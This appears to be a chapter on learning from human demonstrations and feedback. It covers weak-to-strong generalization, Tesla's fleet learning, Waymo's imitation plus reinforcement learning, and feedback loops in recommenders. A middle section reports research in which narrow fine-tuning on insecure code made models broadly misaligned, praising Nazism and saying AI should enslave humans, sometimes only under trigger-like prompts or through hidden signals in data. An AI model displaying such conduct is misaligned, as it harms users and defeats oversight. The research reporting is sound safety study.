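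| Task | Demonstrations | Behavior cloning | T-REX | MinSubFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 116 | 70 | 199 | 198 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 164 | −171 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 671 | 1,335 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,283 | 1,017 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 891 | 526 | 20 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander, human players | 173 | −75 | −569 | 193 |

T-REX beat the average demonstration on three of the five tasks with computer-made demonstrations, but did far worse than the human players. Shah and colleagues explain that a policy trained hard on one estimated reward may neglect everything else. For example, T-REX kept the pole upright but moved the cart around much more than the demonstrators had. MinSubFI beat the average demonstration in every case, though only slightly when the demonstrators were human. The researchers designed MinSubFI and did little tuning of any method, so T-REX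 might have done better with more tuning.

Learning from judgments works best when judging an answer is easier than producing one. A programmer who often forgets to check for an empty list may still recognize the better function when she sees a version with the check beside one without it.

A simple calculation shows how much a model can gain from a user's choices between its outputs. Suppose a user writes a correct function 30% of the time, and so does a model trained to copy her. When she compares a correct function with a faulty one, she picks the correct one 80% of the time. The model writes two versions of each function, she picks one, and the developer trains the model to match her picks. Both versions are correct 9% of the time, and exactly one is correct 42% of the time, so the share of correct functions among her picks is 9% + 0.8 × 42%, or about 43%. If the model matches that share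 each time, two more rounds take it to 57% and then 72%.

In general, if the model is right with probability p and she picks the correct version with probability q, the next round gives

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

This is higher than p whenever q is above one half. If q is exactly one half, the model does not change, and if she more often prefers the faulty version, perhaps because it looks tidier, the model gets worse each round. The calculation assumes that q stays the same, but in practice q may fall as the model improves, because the remaining faults are the ones she finds hardest to see.

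### Strong students with weak teachers

Training also doesn't always make the learner match its data. In 2023 Burns and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a model about as capable as GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. The labels included the weaker model's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the strong model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong one would get 90% after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 78% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 60% of the gap.

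Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes it to the strong model's better internal representations. The strong model may already be able to tell sound arguments from unsound ones, so the labels only need to show it that this distinction matters. It can learn that quickly, but it takes longer to memorize mistakes in the labels that have no clear pattern.

This explanation fits later theoretical work. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that relates the improvement to misfit, or how much the student's answers differ from its teacher's labels. A student that reproduced every label would have no misfit and would repeat every error. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites several 2025 proofs of weak-to-strong generalization in simple models.

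The student still usually does worse than it would with correct labels. *Trust Functions* adds that wrong labels do much more harm when the student has to handle kinds of data it didn't train on. Systematic errors are probably also more harmful than random ones. If a weak teacher always prefers longer answers, a strong student can easily learn that rule.

Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether people will be able to supervise models more capable than themselves. Their result is encouraging, but a strong model may learn people's mistakes more easily than a weak model's mistakes, because language models learn a lot about human error from human text.

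### When a little bad teaching does wide damage

A learner can also turn out much worse than its training examples would suggest. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, it praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

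The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained models on secure code, or on code with the same flaws when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. They concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just their content.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a likely mechanism. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice and found a pattern associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that language models learn to imitate many characters from their original training text. Training on bad advice makes the model more likely to act like a character who would give it, and that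 character behaves badly in other ways too.

The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment depends on the kind of data and on what surrounds it. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. At 5%, or 300 bad answers, the models still passed the tests, although the internal pattern had become stronger.

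In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad advice alone. Training on a random 5% of their 5,900 examples, or about 300, made it as misaligned as training on the full set, while 1% had little effect. The studies used different models and tests, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but good examples probably offset much of the effect of bad ones.

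The bad examples also differed in how much harm they did. A model trained on the full set of bad career advice had a misalignment rate of about 45%. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence on the model's misalignment and retrained the model without some of the examples. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

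Mixing good data with bad may hide the bad data's effects instead of removing them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of the models' answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when told to format its answers as Python code, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time, and some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code.

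The same pattern appeared with recipes. After training on a set in which 20% of the recipes were for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

These results also qualify two earlier findings. Wang and colleagues reported that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after training on 10,000 good conversations, models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the insecure code. They also found misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code that users had asked for, when the test questions resembled the training requests. A similar problem remained after inoculation prompting, which presents the bad behavior as acceptable during training.

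Sometimes the bad teaching isn't visible in the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

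Nearly all of this evidence comes from examples that language models wrote for researchers. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Ordinary users' careless mistakes may therefore be much less dangerous than deliberately bad answers.

### Why the best performer may not be the best teacher

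Learning from whoever does the task best, as Tesla does when it selects recordings of good drivers, can backfire. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four AI models solve the same computer tasks by typing commands, then trained smaller models on about 8,100 successful attempts from each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on a standard test, at 69.4%, but its students scored lowest. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 39.3%, but its students did best. The larger student model scored 20.6% after learning from DeepSeek and 15.5% after learning from Claude.

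DeepSeek was also the hardest teacher to imitate. At the end of training, its student's prediction error was almost three times that of Claude's student. Yang and colleagues think DeepSeek's behavior was harder to predict because it included checking files before changing them, which the student didn't already do. DeepSeek had inspected the relevant file or folder before 13.4% of its actions, compared with 2.5% for Claude.

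Further tests support this explanation. When the researchers stopped training the student to reproduce DeepSeek's checks, its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. When they instructed Claude to inspect files before acting, the score of Claude's student rose to 19.5%. The larger student even did slightly better after training on 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek than after training on 8,100 successful attempts by Claude.

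All the students remained far worse than their teachers, and the study covers only four teachers and two sizes of student. But the same problem could easily arise with people. An experienced programmer may fix a bug in one line because she already knows where it is, and a model that copies her edit won't learn how to find the next one.

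## Cars that learn from their drivers

Tesla trains its driving software partly on recordings of its customers' driving. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. An owner can teach the software either by driving the car herself or by taking over from it. In this approach, which engineers call fleet learning, the cars only collect recordings, and Tesla trains the software centrally and sends it to them as an update.

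### From the road to the training set

In 2023 almost two million Teslas were collecting billions of video frames a day, according to *Cars that learn from humans*, a passage in Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023). No company could upload or label that much video, so the selection starts in the car:

1. Engineers write triggers, which are conditions that the car's computer checks for during a drive, such as hard braking.
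2. When a trigger fires, the computer saves a short clip with the video, the speed and the driver's use of the wheel and pedals. Tesla takes clips from owners who have opted in and from its own test drivers, as *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024) explains.
3. People or larger networks label the clip.
4. Tesla trains a new version on the enlarged collection, tests it and installs it, sometimes first as a silent copy that has no control over the car.

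Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, said in a 2021 talk that his team had written 221 triggers for a single project on judging the distance and speed of other vehicles. One fired when the network detected brake lights on a car that was speeding up.

In what Tesla calls shadow mode, a second copy of the driving software receives the same camera images as the active software and computes what it would do, but doesn't control the car. Suppose an owner brakes sharply on a residential street where the second copy would have kept going. The mismatch triggers an upload, and her braking becomes a candidate demonstration for training.

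This works best for predictions. If the network predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in, the recording shows a few seconds later whether it did, so nobody has to label the clip. The recording doesn't show whether a driving decision was right. The owner may have braked for a child or to read a house number, and because she was in control, the recording can't show what would have happened if the silent copy had been driving.

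### Why people take the wheel

A takeover seems more informative, because the software was driving and a person decided to stop it. In the first part of the clip, the software drives into some situation, and in the second, the driver gets the car out of it. A developer can treat the first part as behavior to avoid and use the second as a demonstration.

When a driver takes over from the software, it is hard to tell when the software went wrong. People need a second or so to react, and many wait to see whether the software will correct itself. The mistake may therefore have come several seconds before the takeover, in which case training that penalizes only the software's last action will penalize the wrong one.

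Drivers sometimes take over from the software for safety. Former Tesla workers told Reuters (2026) about clips in which drivers took over at the last second because Full Self-Driving (FSD) had failed to recognize pedestrians in crosswalks. But drivers also take over because they are in a hurry, because the software missed a turn, or because they have changed their minds about where to go. In April 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tried a new version and tapped the accelerator when he thought the car was too deferential at a four-way stop. A system that learned from that tap would become less deferential.

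Developers can find out why drivers took over in some cases. They can replay the clip in a simulator to see whether the software would have hit anything, and since 2023 Tesla has let drivers record a short voice message after taking over. They can also look for places where the same problem recurs. Peterson reports in The Information that Tesla's engineers noticed problems when customers used FSD in the Sunset District of San Francisco. If 50 drivers take over at one junction, sudden changes of plan can't explain most of the cases, but shared impatience still could, because it is a systematic error.

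The absence of a takeover is ambiguous too. The driver may have approved of what the software did, or may not have been looking.

These ambiguities matter more because of how Tesla measured progress. Musk told the team to optimize the number of miles cars travel between interventions, and the engineers put up 85-inch screens showing the current figure. A former employee told Reuters that the figure on similar screens in Tesla's Utah office went "up and down like the stock market". The figure rises when the software gets safer, but also when the software does something unlawful that drivers like, when drivers pay less attention, or when they use FSD on easier roads.

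### Grading the drivers

Tesla's software used to rely on rules that engineers wrote in hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The version Musk tried in 2023 chose its path mainly with a neural network trained to imitate people. By early that year, Isaacson writes, the project had analyzed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. The network worked well only after training on at least a million clips, and it became really good after about 1.5 million.

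Isaacson asked whether such a system would be only as good as the average driver. Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, said no, "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well." Human graders, many of them in Buffalo, New York, assessed the clips. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

Shroff's answer is right about some mistakes. Suppose 5% of clips contain a driving error, and graders reject 80% of those clips along with 10% of the good ones. Errors then make up only about 1.2% of what remains. The graders don't need to find an exceptional driver. Because they select individual clips, they can keep an ordinary driver's good moments and discard her lapses, which produces something like an average driver who is never distracted.

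The calculation changes if the graders do not see the behavior as an error. Suppose 60% of clips show drivers following the car ahead too closely, and the graders see nothing wrong with it. They reject these clips no more often than any others, so tailgating still appears in 60% of the training clips. Selecting clips this way can make the system better than the average driver only in ways that the graders notice and care about.

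Musk's standard is the one a passenger would use. Passengers reward smooth, prompt rides and avoid drivers who frighten them, which encourages much of what makes driving safe. But few would lower a driver's rating for rolling through an empty junction at walking pace instead of stopping.

Tesla's labelers, who mark up video to train the software, have described other instructions that put human custom above the rules. Some of the 17 current and former workers interviewed by Business Insider said that managers had told them to ignore signs prohibiting U-turns or right turns on red. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* reports that one worker thought the aim was a car that drives like a human and not like "a robot that's just following the rules". According to the passage that Quartz reprints, the workers meant that they would not train the system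 to obey these signs. That is a weaker charge than teaching it to disobey them, although a system that copies drivers and never learns about the signs may disobey them anyway.

Workers also told Business Insider that they had to prioritize flaws encountered by Musk or by people who post driving videos online. Four former employees similarly told Reuters that news reports and social media posts often prompted new projects. A driving habit that nobody films or complains about can therefore wait while publicized flaws get attention.

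A developer can also hire drivers to teach its cars. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for approval in Europe, describes "Golden Manual" data, which trained operators collect by driving the cars themselves. They had driven nearly two million miles in Europe for this purpose. Tesla can instruct these operators to follow a particular rule, which it can't easily do with its customers.

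### The stop sign

US drivers must come to a complete stop at a stop sign, but many slow down and roll through. Tesla's software has done the same, for two different reasons at different times.

In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because engineers had programmed them to roll through stop signs under certain conditions. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* lists these conditions. The driver had to enable the function, the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility had to be good, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* (Stumpf, 2022) reports that drivers got the function by choosing the "Average"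 or "Assertive" profile. Because the rolling stop was a separate function, Tesla could remove it by switching it off.

The problem returned with the planner that imitates people, and it is harder to remove there. In August 2023 Musk broadcast a drive with the new version and said that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. At one junction the car slowed, crossed the painted line and carried on. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who ran the software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs.

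Tesla did not publish the data behind this figure, and it is unclear what Elluswamy was counting. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* describes the 0.5% as drivers who come to a complete halt at *all* stop signs. That would be much less striking, because a driver who stops fully 95% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of doing so at 100 signs in a row. Most recordings could still show a full stop under this reading, whereas only one in 200 would under Kothari's.

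Musk's other remarks fit the second reading better. According to Kothari, Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Tesla would have had little need to do this if full stops had been common in the data.

When most drivers roll through stop signs, a majority vote favors the wrong behavior, but training on selected recordings can still teach a car to stop. Even if only one recording in 200 shows a full stop, two million recordings of stop signs contain 10,000 full stops. A large fleet can supply examples of almost any behavior, but someone has to decide which behavior is right and search for it, so the graders' judgment limits the car more than the drivers' skill does.

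The rare full stops may also be unusual in other ways. If people mostly stop fully when a pedestrian is crossing or a police car is waiting, a network trained on those clips may learn to stop fully only in those situations. Tesla would also need examples of full stops at empty junctions, and its hired drivers are the obvious people to provide them.

Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach* reported in 2023 that US officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to creep through stop signs as people do.

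Stop signs were still one of FSD's weaker points in 2025. Tesla drove fixed routes in six European cities with a safety driver, and counted a test as failed if the driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or lawful. The software passed 92.9% of 2,707 tests at stop signs, its second-worst result among 24 types of situation. It passed more than 99% of tests at ordinary intersections. Tesla recorded none of the 191 failures at stop signs as safety-critical, and does not say how many were rolling stops.

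### Speeding: a habit or a setting?

Reuters interviewed nine former labelers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer for its May 2026 investigation. Five said that FSD clips regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One said that after Tesla introduced a mode called "Mad Max", labelers regularly saw cars exceed the limit by 20 to 30 mph. Another reported a car driving 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions.

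The testimony is good evidence that FSD speeds and that the people responsible for training knew, but it doesn't show why FSD speeds. Drivers can choose the "Mad Max" mode, which allows more aggressive driving, so at least some of the speeding is more like the old rolling-stop function than a habit copied from drivers. A car may also speed because its software misread the limit. The clearest sign of a learned habit would be a car that speeds on an empty road, in its gentlest mode, when it has read the limit correctly.

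Tesla argues that some speeding is correct, and has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the speed limit it detects when this suits the surrounding traffic. As evidence, Tesla examined 708 moments when the car was already over the detected limit with other vehicles nearby. After excluding the slowest of these moments, it found that the car was faster than the median of the surrounding traffic in only 12 of the remaining 680.

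This comparison shows that FSD rarely outpaces fast-moving traffic. It can't show how often FSD speeds, because Tesla picked only moments when it was speeding. It also can't show what FSD does with no other cars around. And it treats other drivers' speed as the standard, so a car doing 40 in a 30 zone passes if everyone else is doing 40.

### How small errors grow

Small errors would still compound even if the grading were perfect. If every clip shows a careful driver in the middle of the lane, the network has few examples of how to steer back after drifting 30 centimeters toward the edge. Stricter grading can make this worse, because rejecting every clip in which the driver drifts also removes the examples of drivers recovering.

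The effect depends on the length of the drive. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let ε be the probability that the network makes a mistake in a situation of the kind its teachers showed. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and every later decision is bad as well. A mistake at step t then spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected number of bad steps is roughly

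ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ε × T² / 2

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a one-minute drive. If ε is one in 10,000, the formula gives 18 bad decisions. Doubling the drive to two minutes gives 72, four times as many. If the car recovered from each mistake within a second, it would average about 0.6 bad decisions in one minute and 1.2 in two, so the total would grow only in proportion to the length of the drive.

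Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the extra cost of behavior cloning can grow with the square of T. The following year, with Geoffrey Gordon, they published DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which works like this:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
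4. Add her answers to the data, train again on everything, and repeat from step 2.

DAgger guarantees that the learned policy incurs at most about u × ε × T more penalty than the expert. Here ε is the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, T is the number of time steps, and u is the most penalty a single mistake can add if the expert acts from then on. The bound grows linearly with T as long as the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. On a cliff road, where recovery may be impossible, u is very large and the guarantee is of little use.

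Letting a half-trained policy drive on public roads to find its mistakes would be reckless. Driver takeovers are the practical substitute, but they leave more gaps than DAgger does. Drivers tolerate a 30-centimeter drift and step in only when something alarms them, so the data contain many late corrections and few of the small adjustments that would have made them unnecessary. Shadow mode doesn't fill this gap, because a policy running in shadow mode encounters only the situations that the active driver has reached.

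In 2018, researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also found that imitation alone was not enough. They had trained a network called ChauffeurNet on about 30 million examples of human driving, equivalent to about 60 days at the wheel. They improved it by shifting the car out of position in recorded clips and training the network to return to the original path. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

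### Adding a reward

*Imitation Is Not Enough*, which Waymo researchers published in 2022, took the penalties further by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. The policy drove in a simulator built from real recordings, so it experienced the consequences of its own mistakes. It learned both to assign high probability to the human driver's recorded actions and to avoid collisions and the edge of the road.

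Imitating drivers and avoiding collisions each make up for a weakness in the other. A policy trained only to avoid collisions might crawl along or swerve in ways that confuse other drivers, and imitation discourages that. But demonstrations include few dangerous situations, because careful drivers rarely get into them. A policy that is also trained to avoid collisions can crash thousands of times in the simulator and learn from each crash without a demonstration.

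The researchers trained their models on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and sorted their test scenes by difficulty. Imitation alone did well in easy scenes, but in the hardest ones the combined method reduced failures by more than 38%. They ran the tests in simulation, so the results depended on how realistically the simulated cars behaved.

Waymo now goes further in this direction. In December 2025 it described a system in which one model drives, another simulates the world and a third, the critic, scores the driving. The critic also searches recordings from Waymo's driverless cars for poor decisions. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments and trains on them. Much of the teaching therefore comes from Waymo's definition of good driving rather than from drivers' behavior, although a fault in that definition would spread as drivers' shared habits do.

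The contrast with Tesla is less sharp than it was in 2023. Elluswamy said in October 2025 that Tesla had also built a learned simulator and could use it for reinforcement learning.

### Better than which drivers?

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries, a reduction of 82%, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, it calculates a reduction of 95%.

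Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and it adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit every city. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end crashes.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, supports the main result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate of these crashes was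 4% higher than for people, though the sample was small.

These numbers are strong evidence that a system can drive better than the average human. They are weaker evidence that a learner can surpass its teachers. The human figures include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, as IIHS's president points out. A system that perfectly copied a sober, attentive driver and never got tired would beat that average without being better than its teacher at her best.

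The comparison also cannot show how much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, because Waymo's cars also have laser and radar sensors that cover every direction, and Waymo maps a city in detail before starting service there. To isolate the effect of the training method, Waymo would have to run the same cars on the same streets with a policy trained by imitation alone. The simulator results from 2022 come closest to that test.

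The comparison also leaves out freeways, where the cars have had trouble. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Construction zones change from day to day, so recordings of past driving may be a poor guide to new ones.

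Tesla also reports that cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. Tesla cautions that this is not a causal estimate, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on and the company can't adjust for traffic or weather. It was less careful in claiming that FSD was ten times safer than the average driver. That claim compared Tesla crashes that set off an airbag with other cars' crashes that needed a tow truck. A statistician who made a like-for-like count for Reuters found a factor of about three, and that count still compared fairly new Teslas with much older cars.

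Even a flawless version of Tesla's comparison would measure the software together with the person supervising it. If an owner grabs the wheel and prevents a crash, the trip still counts as a safe one with FSD.

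## Clicks, watch time and feedback loops in recommender systems

Recommender systems select and order videos, songs, posts or products for each user. They learn from behavior that they have partly shaped, because a video service, for example, chooses which videos its users can click on.

Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes how Facebook gathers videos partly based on what the user has recently watched, then orders them by predicted engagement (behavior such as watching, liking and commenting). What a user watches today therefore affects what Facebook offers tomorrow, and so what the user can watch then.

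### How a small lead grows

A feedback loop is the situation in which a system's own outputs shape the behavior that it next learns from. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe one round of the loop in three steps:

1. The system's current model θ_t chooses a set of items a_t to show.
2. The user gives feedback c_t, for example by clicking on some of them.
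3. The system uses θ_t, a_t and c_t to compute its next model, θ_t+1.

The trouble comes from what a count of clicks contains:

expected clicks = people who see the item × chance that a person who sees it clicks

Only the chance of a click depends on how good the item is. The system itself decides how many people see it.

Suppose videos A and B are equally good, so 10% of the people who see either one click on it. A service has 1,000 visitors a day and shows each visitor one of the two. On the first day, it happens to show A to 600 people and B to 400. After that, it divides visitors in proportion to the square of each video's clicks on the previous day, a simple stand-in for any ranking rule that favors the video with more clicks.

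| Day | People who see A | People who see B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 692 | 308 | 69 | 31 |
| 3 | 835 | 165 | 84 | 16 |

By the third day, A gets about five times as many clicks as B, although neither the videos nor the viewers have changed. If the service divided its visitors in direct proportion to clicks, the split would stay at 60 to 40, but the service would never discover that A's lead was an accident.

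### Correcting for what people saw

Real services usually show a list, and people click more on items near the top whatever those items are, which is called position bias. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) approximate this bias by multiplying the appeal of the item in place n by n^−0.8. An item in tenth place then has about 16% of the appeal it would have at the top.

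A developer can correct for differences in exposure with inverse propensity weighting, which divides clicks by the probability that a user saw the item. Suppose a service has 100 users. All of them see item A, and 40 click on it. Each user has a one-in-five chance of seeing item B, and 10 click on it. A looks four times as popular, but the corrected counts are

A: 40 / 1 = 40
B: 10 / 0.2 = 50

Each click on B represents an average of five that the service would have recorded if it had shown B to everyone.

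This only works if the developer knows the probabilities. A service can log what it put on the screen, but not what people looked at. If a quarter of users actually saw B, its corrected count is 40 and its lead disappears. The probabilities also can't be zero, because an item that nobody could see has no clicks to scale up. Services can give every item some chance of being seen by showing a few at random, but some users then get worse recommendations.

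The correction also makes the estimates less precise. In this example, the standard deviation is about 5 clicks for A's count and 15 for B's corrected count, because each click on B counts five times. B's lead of 10 could easily be due to chance. If each user had only a 1% chance of seeing B, the standard deviation of its corrected count would be about 70. Developers often cap the weights, which reduces this variance but brings back some of the original bias.

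### From clicks to copied answers

Developers of language models have a similar problem when they learn from implicit feedback. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use the example of a user who copies an answer. People often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy a reply in a casual chat, however much they like it. The study treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts, each of which is either 0 or 1:

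copied = liked × acted

A user who copies an answer liked it, but a user who doesn't may have disliked it, not bothered to copy it, or both.

Suppose a reward model estimates that a user has a 70% chance of liking an answer. If people copy 90% of the factual answers they like, a factual answer that the user didn't copy has only a 19% chance of being one they liked. If people copy only 20% of the chat replies they like, an uncopied chat reply still has a 65% chance of being one they liked. ImplicitRM trains one network to predict whether users like an answer and another to predict whether they take an action such as copying it. It uses both to estimate probabilities like these, trains on the estimates, and repeats.

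On the HelpSteer dataset, ImplicitRM explained 31% of the variation in people's preferences. A model that treated every uncopied answer as a bad one explained 12%, and ordinary inverse propensity weighting explained 6%. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary weighting still counts uncopied answers as dislikes. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, ImplicitRM explained 79%, compared with 55% and 59% for the other two methods.

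These results are based on simulated copying, generated from datasets of explicit ratings on the assumption that people only copy answers they like. A user who pastes a terrible answer into a complaint would violate this assumption.

Copy counts alone also can't show how many users like an answer separately from how often those users copy it, a problem similar to separating goals from mistakes. If 70% of users like an answer and 20% of those users copy it, 14% of all users copy it. The share is the same if 20% like it and 70% of those users copy it. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right, but nobody can confirm those estimates from copies alone.

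### What happens after many rounds

Chaney and colleagues simulated what happens when a service keeps retraining on behavior that its own recommendations have influenced. They created communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and compared six ways of recommending items, including by popularity, by what a user's friends had chosen, at random, and by the user's true preferences. They either trained each system once, after 50 rounds, or retrained it in every round after the tenth.

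The similarity between two users' choices was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen. If two people have each watched ten videos, five of them the same, their similarity is 5/15, or 33%. After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the effect faded. With repeated training, every system except the random one made users more alike than their tastes justified, without increasing their enjoyment. Users who got less value from the service had generally become more similar to their closest match.

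In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users less alike and better off. They also recommend that services at least record which recommender was running when they collected each piece of data, so that researchers can later try to separate the recommender's influence from users' tastes.

Tastes changed too in a simulation by Jiang and colleagues. A click made the user slightly more interested in an item, and seeing it without clicking made the user slightly less interested. The recommender showed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Under every selection method except random choice, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most.

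More accurate predictions narrowed users' interests faster. A recommender that knew a user's current interests exactly and always showed the top five items did this faster than recommenders that had to learn by experimenting. Large random changes to the ranking slowed the narrowing, but small ones sped it up because they helped the recommender find the items whose appeal grew fastest. Combining random exploration with a steady supply of new items was the most effective remedy.

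The simulation shows which kinds of recommender would make people's interests become extreme faster, if those interests do reinforce themselves. It can't show that real interests behave this way, because it assumes a rule that guarantees they become extreme.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of a loop among real users, from a 2023 field experiment on X, formerly Twitter. The experiment randomly assigned people to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. About 5,000 people completed the experiment, which lasted seven weeks on average.

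Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm later followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Among people who already used the algorithm, the share was about 10% whether or not they switched it off. Gauthier and colleagues explain that people follow accounts that the algorithm shows them and then keep following them. The algorithm's past choices can therefore keep shaping a chronological feed. The result for new users of the algorithm rests on only 556 people whose follow lists the researchers could collect, and the experiment didn't test how the effect grows over further rounds.

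### Noisy clicks and unwanted clicks

People make two complaints about learning from clicks. One is that clicks are noisy, because a thumb can slip or a video can keep playing after the viewer has left the room. More data will average out such errors to the extent that they are random. The other is that clicks accurately record impulses that people don't endorse. More data of the same kind won't help with this, because someone who meant to watch one video and watched 20 did choose each of them.

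*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a recommender system to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive part and a deliberate part. It uses four quantities:

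- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate part while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate part still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive part, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

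A visit has two phases. The user first watches 1 / (1 − q) items on average while the deliberate part is interested, gaining v − W from each. The impulsive part then keeps the user there for another p / (1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. This gives

expected items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. With v = 2 and W = 1, different kinds of content give these results:

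| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

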